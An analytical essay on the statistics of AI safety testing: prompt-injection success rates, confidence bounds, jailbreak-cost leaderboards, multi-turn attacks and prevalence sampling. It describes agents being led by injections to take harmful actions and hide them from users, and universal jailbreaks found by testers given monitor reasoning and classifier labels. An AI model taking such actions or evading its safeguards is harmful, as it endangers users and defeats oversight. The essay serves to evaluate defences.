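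### When the two units disagree

The Mythos 5 results seem contradictory because, with the probes on, the attempt success rate falls slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rises from 8 to 11. There were about 36 successes across 8 scenarios without the probes and about 33 across 11 with them.

Chance can easily produce this. Suppose a scenario has a 0.5% chance of breaking on each attempt. Over 200 attempts, it has a 63% chance of breaking at least once, and otherwise it will look safe. If a test includes several such scenarios, the number that break can vary from run to run. Similarly, in the computer-use results for Opus 4.8 with thinking on, the probes cut successful attempts from about 200 to 143, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8. Neither result is good evidence that probes make an agent easier to attack, but there is also little evidence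 that they help Mythos 5 in coding.

Counting by attempts and counting by scenarios can also rank models differently. With thinking and probes on, Sonnet 5 does better than Opus 5 by attempts (0.09% against 0.18%) but worse by scenarios (5 against 4). The differences are about seven successes and one scenario, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

Neither the success rate per attempt nor the share of scenarios broken can show whether Opus 5 is more vulnerable when browsing or coding, because the two tests used attacks from different sources and allowed different numbers of attempts per scenario (10 for browsing and 200 for coding). In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 with thinking and without safeguards succeeded on 3.70% of attempts, nearly seven times the rate in the coding test. However, they succeeded in only 11 of 129 browser scenarios (8.5%), compared with 32.5% of coding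 scenarios, which is almost four times as high.

### From one attempt to fifteen

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. We can check this using the card's figures from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic reports the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

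| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, predicted by the formula | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The reported figure is below the prediction for all three models. For Opus 5 the shortfall is small, and rounding accounts for much of it because the true one-attempt rate could be as low as 0.15%, which would lower the prediction to 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the result for Sol, where the formula predicts nearly twice the reported rate.

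The likely cause, as in the jailbreak tests, is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If an attacker had a 14.5% chance per attempt against Sol in six of the 28 scenarios and no chance in the other 22, the average chance per attempt would be 3.1%, as reported. Fifteen attempts would break each of the six easy scenarios about 90% of the time and the other 22 never, for an overall rate of about 19%. A scenario counts as broken only once, so further successes in an easy scenario don't raise the fifteen-attempt rate. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but any such unevenness makes the success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts.

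The coding figures fit the same explanation. If every attempt had had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13. In the browser test, a uniform 3.70% chance would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios in ten attempts each, but only 11 broke. Attacks on those 11 worked more than 40% of the time. The 3.70% average therefore describes hardly any of the browser scenarios, since most never broke and the few that did took only two or three tries.

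This makes it risky to estimate the success rate for one number of attempts from the rate for another. Someone who extrapolated from Sol's one-attempt rate alone would overestimate the fifteen-attempt rate by a factor of almost two. The ratio between the models' rates also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic writes that an attacker is 10 times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5, which is true at fifteen attempts. At one attempt the ratio is about 15, though rounding makes that figure imprecise.

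### How 2,800 attempts can be worth fewer than 200

Any rate from a finite test is uncertain. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. Wilson's method, a standard binomial formula for counts of successes and failures, gives an interval of 0.42% to 0.75% for 45 successes in 8,000 independent attempts, and 20% to 48% for 13 broken scenarios out of 40.

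The first interval is too narrow because the attempts are not independent. Attempts at the same scenario share a task, a hiding place for the injected text and a harmful action, so they tend to succeed or fail together. This clustering can be severe, as in the computer-use results for Opus 5. In those tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 per version.

| Opus 5 in computer use | Successes in 2,800 attempts | Attempt rate | Broken scenarios |
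|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no probes | 15 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Thinking, probes | 7 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| No thinking, no probes | 11 | 0.39% | 1 of 14 |
| No thinking, probes | 12 | 0.43% | 1 of 14 |

In every version, all the successes came from a single scenario. The per-attempt success rate would have been 0% without that scenario, and would have roughly doubled if the test had included a second one like it.

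We can put a number on the lost information. For a total of N attempts, with m attempts per scenario, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ measures how alike attempts at the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than attempts at different scenarios) to 1 (always the same result). In the first row of the table, ρ is about 0.07. Because m is 200, even this small ρ makes the divisor about 15, so the 2,800 attempts carry as much information about the average rate as roughly 190 independent ones. The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, is then about 0.54 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Testing more scenarios would reduce it, but making more attempts at the same 14 would barely change it.

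Without thinking, the success rate per attempt rises from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes are on. Anthropic notes in the card that this is one additional success in 2,800 attempts and is "not distinguishable from noise". That is right, and the same caution applies to the fall from 0.54% to 0.25% with thinking on. That fall is eight fewer successes, and each of the two counts comes from a single scenario. The probes may well have helped, but the evidence covers only a small part of what an agent could meet on a screen.

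Clustering also weakens Anthropic's claim in the card that Opus 5 is "somewhat less robust" than Sonnet 5 in coding. With thinking on and no probes, there were about 45 successful attacks on Opus 5 and 25 on Sonnet 5. If all the attempts were independent, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time between two equally robust models. But even if the 45 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 13 broken scenarios, the interval for Opus 5 would widen to about 0.3% to 0.8%, which includes Sonnet 5's rate. Attacks succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 5 and 7 for Sonnet 5, a gap that chance would produce more than one time in ten. Both models faced the same 40 scenarios, so per-scenario results would allow a sharper test than the totals.

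The larger differences are clear despite these uncertainties. Without thinking or probes, Opus 4.8 failed in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios and Opus 5 failed in 8. That gap is large enough to conclude, without a careful confidence interval, that Opus 5 resists this attacker better, subject to the earlier doubt about which models were used to develop Shade.

### What zero successes in 129 scenarios rules out

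The browser test has the most scenarios. Anthropic prepared 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers and chose them so that the agent always saw the attack. A program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked. The safeguarded version used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

| Model | Thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
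|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

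Mythos 5 without safeguards failed in more than half of these scenarios, although it did about as well as Opus 5 in coding. A model's resistance to prompt injection varies from one setting to another.

Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, the 95% upper bound. If a fraction p of all scenarios like these could be broken within ten attempts, the chance that none of the 129 would break is (1 − p)^129. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. By the rule of three, the upper bound after zero successes in n independent trials is roughly 3/n. Here 3/129 is 2.3%, or one scenario in 43.

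In this test, the outcomes of attempts at the same scenario were clearly correlated, so ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to use the 1,290 attempts instead of the scenarios, even though 3/1,290 gives a much more reassuring 0.23%. The versions with and without thinking used the same 129 scenarios, so combining them doesn't give 258.

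The rule also shows that Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 differ little once auto mode is on. One broken scenario out of 129 gives an upper bound of about 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for none. The tables alone can't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode on, although it is far safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

Even the 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test. Anthropic selected the environments by hand, so they aren't a random sample of the web, and no interval accounts for kinds of attack that the test left out. A count of zero also can't test Anthropic's claim that the two layers of auto mode fail independently.

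The figures also omit a configuration that people use, the model with the probes alone. Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the test, always has the probes on, even for users who have not chosen auto mode. Anthropic measured the model only with no safeguards and with all of them, so the true rate for those users presumably lies between the two columns.

### What 272,000 human attempts add

The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents built on 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

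Here too, attacks succeeded in a good number of scenarios even though the success rate per attempt was low. People succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The competition had an unusually strict definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about 16% of the time and passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, giving the published success rate of 8.5%. Counting the harmful action alone would have roughly doubled that rate.

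Dziemian and colleagues publish intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% around the 4.82% success rate for agents that use tools. The binomial formula gives an interval about this narrow for 90,000 independent attempts. But those attempts covered only 18 scenarios, and the team notes that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One participant supplied all 63 versions of a single attack template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The intervals describe only the attempts people made, and the rate could change by much more than 0.14 percentage points with other scenarios or without a few of those participants.

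The paper describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. This reasoning accounts for attackers' information but not their skill, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and over first drafts and finished attacks. An expert with a tested attack would do better than the average even with less information.

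### Claude against other developers' models

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was more robust on the Gray Swan benchmark than every other model it tested. The most robust model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within fifteen attempts, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. The two smaller variants of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, reached 30.4% and 43.9%. Gaps this wide are unlikely to be noise, even with only 28 scenarios, but it is less clear what they measure.

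Gray Swan chose the 1,130 attacks because they worked on many of the models in its competition, so the rates apply to proven attacks. Selecting attacks this way can change both the rates and the ranking of models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model, the rate for Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% to 2.5% and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. Gemini had been the most vulnerable model by a wide margin, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier did worse in the rerun.

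Results also depend on which models the attacks first succeeded against. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those collected against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark with many attacks collected against weak models will make strong models look nearly invulnerable. Anthropic warns that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with the rest because the competition that supplied the attacks included that model, so people had written some of them specifically to beat it.

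Anthropic also tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, but tested its rivals' models through public endpoints that may have had them. If they did, the rivals' models are more vulnerable on their own than the figures suggest, and the comparison understates Claude's lead. But customers choose between products with their safeguards running, which the benchmark doesn't compare.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes outdated. The card warns that such sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. After the earlier competition, which Anthropic had proposed, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the data on attacks against its own models so that the lab could make them more robust. The later benchmark has new scenarios, but a lab that had trained on the earlier data might still have an advantage.

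Developers' own documents are no easier to compare. In the months before Opus 5, VentureBeat compared the published results of four companies and found that each took a different approach. Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, and Meta had no equivalent report for a closed model.

### Gray Swan's public tracker

An outside tester who runs every model through the same procedure could remove some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker for this purpose. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. It also does private testing for AI labs and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, so its independence depends partly on how well its conflict-of-interest policy works.

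Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. The units vary, with the benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse giving the chance of a break within one attempt and the one on cheating giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated. For a red-teaming challenge in November 2026, the tracker lists breaks per attempt for 24 models, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

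iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the rates at which prompt injection succeeded within fifteen attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

Nemotron's 11.4% and 94.3% are both attack success rates from the same company's tests. The 11.4% is the share of single attempts by human participants of varying skill that succeeded, while the 94.3% is the chance that at least one of fifteen prepared attacks works. If all scenarios were equally difficult, about 17% of single attacks would have to succeed to produce a 94.3% rate over fifteen attacks, and uneven difficulty would raise that figure. Repetition therefore explains most of the gap, and the different attacks and goals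 could account for the rest.

Argon's 2.3% may not be comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July. Gray Swan's changelog for 2 December refers to version 2.0 of the prompt-injection benchmark. If the December figures come from that version, the two models may have faced different attacks, and the similar percentages would not show that they are equally robust.

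## The search for universal jailbreaks: attack budget and what finding none means

Gray Swan's fifteen-attack rates measure how often attackers succeed within a fixed budget. Testers can also set a definition of success and measure how much it costs to achieve. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI security group in Berkeley, did this for a public leaderboard launched in July 2026, reporting the results in dollars.

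*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. To count as universal, a jailbreak must work on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They sent all 1,500 to each model through the developer's ordinary programming interface, so the developer's own safeguards were running.

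| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert pool was half the size of the random one. On Grok, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would therefore probably have broken Grok with the first combination they tried. The $58 cost applies to an attacker who has the toolkit but doesn't know which techniques work.

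### How the dollar figures are calculated

The team tested each combination in up to three rounds per domain. They first tried it on 8 requests and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than 4. The remaining combinations had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 new requests. Those that passed then had to succeed on at least 54 of the domain's full set of 72.

The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the team's spending on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

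An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to first success. They imagine someone who works through the combinations in random order, tests each on 8 requests, runs the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per request × requests spent on each combination × combinations tried before one passes.

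The team raises the estimate when the working combinations are nearly identical, because it counts ten versions of one trick as a single weakness. It also estimates the budget a less careful attacker would need if they skipped the quick screen and ran the long test on everything.

These methods produce very different cost estimates for the same weakness. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports an average cost of $24 per jailbreak found for cyber requests on Grok 4.5. The estimated cost to first success is $206 for the attacker who screens and $954 for the one who doesn't. When the team varied its assumptions, the dollar amounts changed a great deal but the order of the models stayed the same, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the dollar amounts.

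The announcement also wrongly claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. A combination needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The counts are probably too low. In a check against 600 human-labelled responses, the team's AI judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so some combinations just under the 75% line may belong above it. The check gives little information about how often the judge misses successes on the strongest models, because after review none of the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success. The team did not test whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm.

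### What "none found" rules out

The search found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol, so the $14,200 figure is based on the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random combinations. An attacker choosing combinations at random would therefore need to try at least 333 on average to find one.

Three in 1,000 is a small share, but if the sample was representative, the result is compatible with about 300,000 working combinations among the 100 million. Random search is an inefficient way to find them, and an attacker with a better method would need fewer attempts.

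Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker will have to spend at least $14,200. This is too strong, because $14,200 is a lower bound on the average spend, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, after spending less than a third of that amount.

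The amount is also odd because it is $14,200 for both kinds of attacker and for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the models charge different prices. By the team's formula, an attacker who gives up on a hopeless combination after 8 requests should pay about a thirteenth as much as one who always runs 103. If nearly every combination failed the quick screen, the bound for the careful attacker would be closer to $1,100. The $14,200 looks like a common ceiling on the calculation, and I would not treat it as a price for either model.

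FAR.AI bases its headline that costs vary "over a hundredfold" on comparing this ceiling with the $58 average, which comes from a different calculation. The ratio is about 245 for Grok and 51 for Gemini. For an attacker who skips the screen, Gemini's cyber price is $6,200, less than half the ceiling. The counts of 385 and 231, compared with zero, are much better evidence that the models differ.

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get it to give operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails can be broken with techniques that other developers already defend against. Passing shows that a model has resisted these techniques, but the team states that this does not make it secure.

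### GPT-5.6 Sol under a different search

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the same model's safeguards. The institute reported finding universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every one of several rounds, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

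They had far more access than FAR.AI did. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policies, and how its classifiers labelled each message in real time. Outsiders see only a refusal, but a tester who can see which layer blocked a request, and why, knows what to change next.

Timm and colleagues wrote every attack in FAR.AI's search in advance. They left out methods that adjust to the target's responses, which they consider too expensive to run at this scale. They note that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the search was deliberately not the hardest possible test.

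Fixes made between the two tests could also explain part of the difference. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported before launch, and FAR.AI tested the public model in the week of 13 July. But the institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, so the fixes are weak evidence that none remain. Later users of "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not have the model that FAR.AI tested, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* introduced a second version under the same name.

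The results for GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the model, but the UK institute found one, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

More computing power does not seem to substitute for this kind of insight. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that is over $700,000, about fifty times FAR.AI's $14,200. Under the best attack found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards running, and 0% after further fixes. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% under the same attack, compared with 83.6% normally. The attack had barely reduced the model's ability, so the blocking provided nearly all of the protection.

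### Conversation turns as budget

Most of FAR.AI's attacks ended after one message or a scripted follow-up. A person who gets a refusal can reply, and each further turn gives them another attempt and some information about what triggers refusals.

Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that could adapt over several turns on 15 closed models from five developers. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

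| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning have nearly the same rate on single prompts, but over several turns one has the lowest rate of the 15 and the other the highest. A buyer who compared only single-prompt rates would miss this difference.

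Conley and Chang are right that a single-turn rate is a poor guide to the multi-turn rate, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker who is allowed several turns can stop after the first, so with the same goals and opening prompts, extra turns could not make an attacker less successful. Yet all three Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 percentage points below their single-turn rates. The two tests must have differed in something else, such as the goals, the quality of the prompts or what counted as one attack.

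The multi-turn rates are also less certain than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, and those within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. The prompts were chosen partly because they tend to succeed, and the tests left out the filters that a finished product might add. Conley and Chang warn against reading the rates as estimates of how often such failures happen in real use.

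Long tasks can favor the defender. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needs a fresh jailbreak for each one faces rapidly growing effort. If each turn has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and a single block ends the task, a fifty-turn task would succeed about 0.5% of the time. This is the reverse of best-of-K counting, where one success in many tries is enough. The protection disappears if the attacker can retry a blocked turn or has a universal jailbreak that works on every turn, which is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

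### The parts of an attack budget

A report that testers found no universal jailbreak, or found one within hours, is hard to interpret without the rest of the attack budget. A full description of the budget covers attempts, turns, compute, money, expert hours, access, feedback from the target, the stopping rule, and whether bans or detection would have cut the attack short. The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol differ on nearly all of these.

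| Part of the budget | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,500 combinations, each on at least 8 requests per domain | Not given in OpenAI's card |
| Turns | One message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Included long agent tasks |
| Compute and money | Priced per request; no spending total given for Sol | Not given |
| Expert hours | One red-teamer chose 500 combinations; hours not given | Often hours per jailbreak |
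| Access | Public programming interface | Monitor's reasoning and exact policy wording |
| Feedback | None used | Live classifier labels |
| Stopping rule | Run the whole list through the three rounds | Several rounds, with fixes in response |
| Bans and detection | Not included in the price | Not given |

If a team's stopping rule is to keep working until it succeeds, it will eventually report success against any system that can be broken, however well defended. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The time this took is a better measure of how the systems differ. The institute needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies gives what may be the same comparison as 10 minutes and 7 hours. He also reports 5 hours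 for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a reported time should also specify the domain.

Account bans could limit an attacker as much as money does. FAR.AI's first round alone involved 60,000 requests per model, 40 for each of 1,500 combinations. If one request in a hundred led to a ban, an attacker running that round against one model would lose 600 accounts. OpenAI says it may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited help, but it doesn't give a ban rate that could be used to calculate the added cost.

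### Do generous budgets exaggerate the danger?

Developers can fairly object that few criminals have FAR.AI's toolkit, and that none should have OpenAI's classifier labels. A jailbreak that took the institute hours might take an outsider weeks, or the outsider might lose access to their account before finding it. On this view, test results become less representative of real attacks as testers get more help.

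This is a good objection to using the institute's hours as a forecast, but it applies only to the search. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without the skill, money or inside information that went into finding it. If 1,000 people shared one that cost $14,200, the cost would be $14.20 per person. An attacker can also skip an expensive model and use a cheap one, provided it is capable enough.

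Developers can find and block a jailbreak that circulates widely, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer, but has to do all the work of finding it.

A reasonable attack budget therefore depends on how long a shared jailbreak keeps working, which none of these tests measured. If an attack has to be rebuilt for every request, each attacker has to do all the work, so a modest budget is more realistic. For universal jailbreaks in the mass-casualty domains, I think a generous budget is the better choice, because a single capable user could do enormous damage before the developer blocks the attack.

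## How often GPT-5.4 misbehaves in ordinary use: measuring prevalence

To measure how often a model fails people who aren't attacking it, developers have to sample real use and label the sample. Social media companies worked out how to do both before AI developers needed to, and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 use similar methods.

### Sampling what people see

To estimate prevalence, Meta samples content views and asks reviewers to label what each view showed. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook explained in 2018 that the time a post stays up doesn't matter in itself. In 2019, it compared the method to an air-quality station, which tests a little air to estimate the concentration of pollutants.

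Meta acknowledges that this measure assumes harm is proportional to views. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views, but it leaves out private messages. When a violation is so rare that the sample contains too few examples, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 4 views in 10,000. That limit can move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports even when prevalence hasn't changed.

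Changes in labelling can also affect measured prevalence. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples, so users may have seen no more of this content than before.

### Pinterest's weighted samples

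Simple random sampling works poorly for rare violations. If the true prevalence is 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 views will contain five violations on average, but could easily contain two or nine. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Pinterest oversamples the posts most likely to violate a policy, then corrects for the oversampling.

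Let Cⱼ be the number of views that post j received in a day, and let Yⱼ be 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Prevalence by views, added up over all posts, is

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ.

Pinterest's safety models already give each post a risk score. On each draw, the sampler picks post i with a probability pᵢ that rises with the post's views and its score. Once the sampled posts have labels, the estimate of θ, added up over the sample only, is

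θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ).

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the oversampling. If two posts have equal views but one was ten times as likely to be sampled, that post counts a tenth as much as the other.

Suppose a platform has a million posts with equal views. A safety model gives 100,000 of them a high score, and 1,000 of those violate the policy. The other 900,000 get a low score, and 100 of those violate it. True prevalence is 1,100 in a million, or 0.11%. If the sampler is ten times as likely to pick a high-scoring post as a low-scoring one, a sample of 19,000 will contain about 10,000 high-scoring posts, 100 of them violating, and 9,000 low-scoring posts, 1 of them violating. The raw rate is 101 in 19,000, or 0.53%, which is nearly five times too high. The estimator counts each low-scoring post ten times and gives (100 + 10) / (10,000 + 90,000), or 0.11%. A simple random sample of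 the same size would contain only about 21 violations, not 101, and give a less precise estimate.

In production, weighting by risk score made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. The safety model only affects which posts get a label, so a less accurate model makes the estimate less certain but doesn't bias it. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted posts can still change a day's estimate substantially.

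A large language model labels Pinterest posts, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model must do well enough on posts that experts have already labelled, and people then check a random part of each day's sample. The team reports that the model's accuracy is within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and that labelling costs fell by more than 90%. Pinterest has described its method but keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

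### A 1% false-positive rate

Cheap labels make daily measurement possible, but a judge's false positives distort the measured rate most when violations are rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 chatbot replies violate a policy, a true rate of 0.05%. A judge catches all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,950. It then reports about 1,050 violations, a rate of 1.05%. That is 21 times the true rate, and only about one in 21 flagged replies is an actual violation.

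The judge's errors would also make changes in the true rate hard to detect. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise only from 1.05% to 1.10%. If the true rate stayed the same but the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the measured rate would rise twice as much, and the model would appear to have become less safe.

Weighted sampling doesn't solve this problem, because the weights restore harmless posts, and the false alarms among them, to their full share of the total. The standard correction for judge error, which Dobi and colleagues describe as optional, works only if someone knows the false-positive rate very precisely. People would have to label about 600,000 harmless replies to measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.025 percentage points, which is half the true violation rate in this example. Having people read the 1,050 flagged replies and count the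 real violations takes far less work and leaves only the judge's misses uncorrected.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) has two tables on disallowed content that measure different things. For one, OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For the other, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, the previous model in the series, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each.

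Both tables give the share of replies that do not violate a policy. For harassment, that share is 99.9534% on ordinary traffic, so 0.0466% of replies violate the policy, or 46.6 in every 100,000. On the hard prompts, the share is 0.790, so 21% of replies violate the policy.

| Category | Violations on hard prompts | Violations per 100,000 replies on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 46.6 |
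| Violence | 16.9% | 13.3 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 47.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 22.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 10.1 |

No single factor converts the hard-prompt rates into the ordinary rates. The hard-prompt rate is about 450 times the ordinary rate for harassment, 1,270 times for violence and 127 times for violent wrongdoing. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the hard prompts but broke the policy in about one in 10,000 ordinary replies. In the same card, OpenAI estimates gender bias in typical use by testing the model on prompts it considers ten times as difficult as normal traffic and dividing the result by ten. Judging by the disallowed-content figures, an estimate made this way could be wrong by a large factor.

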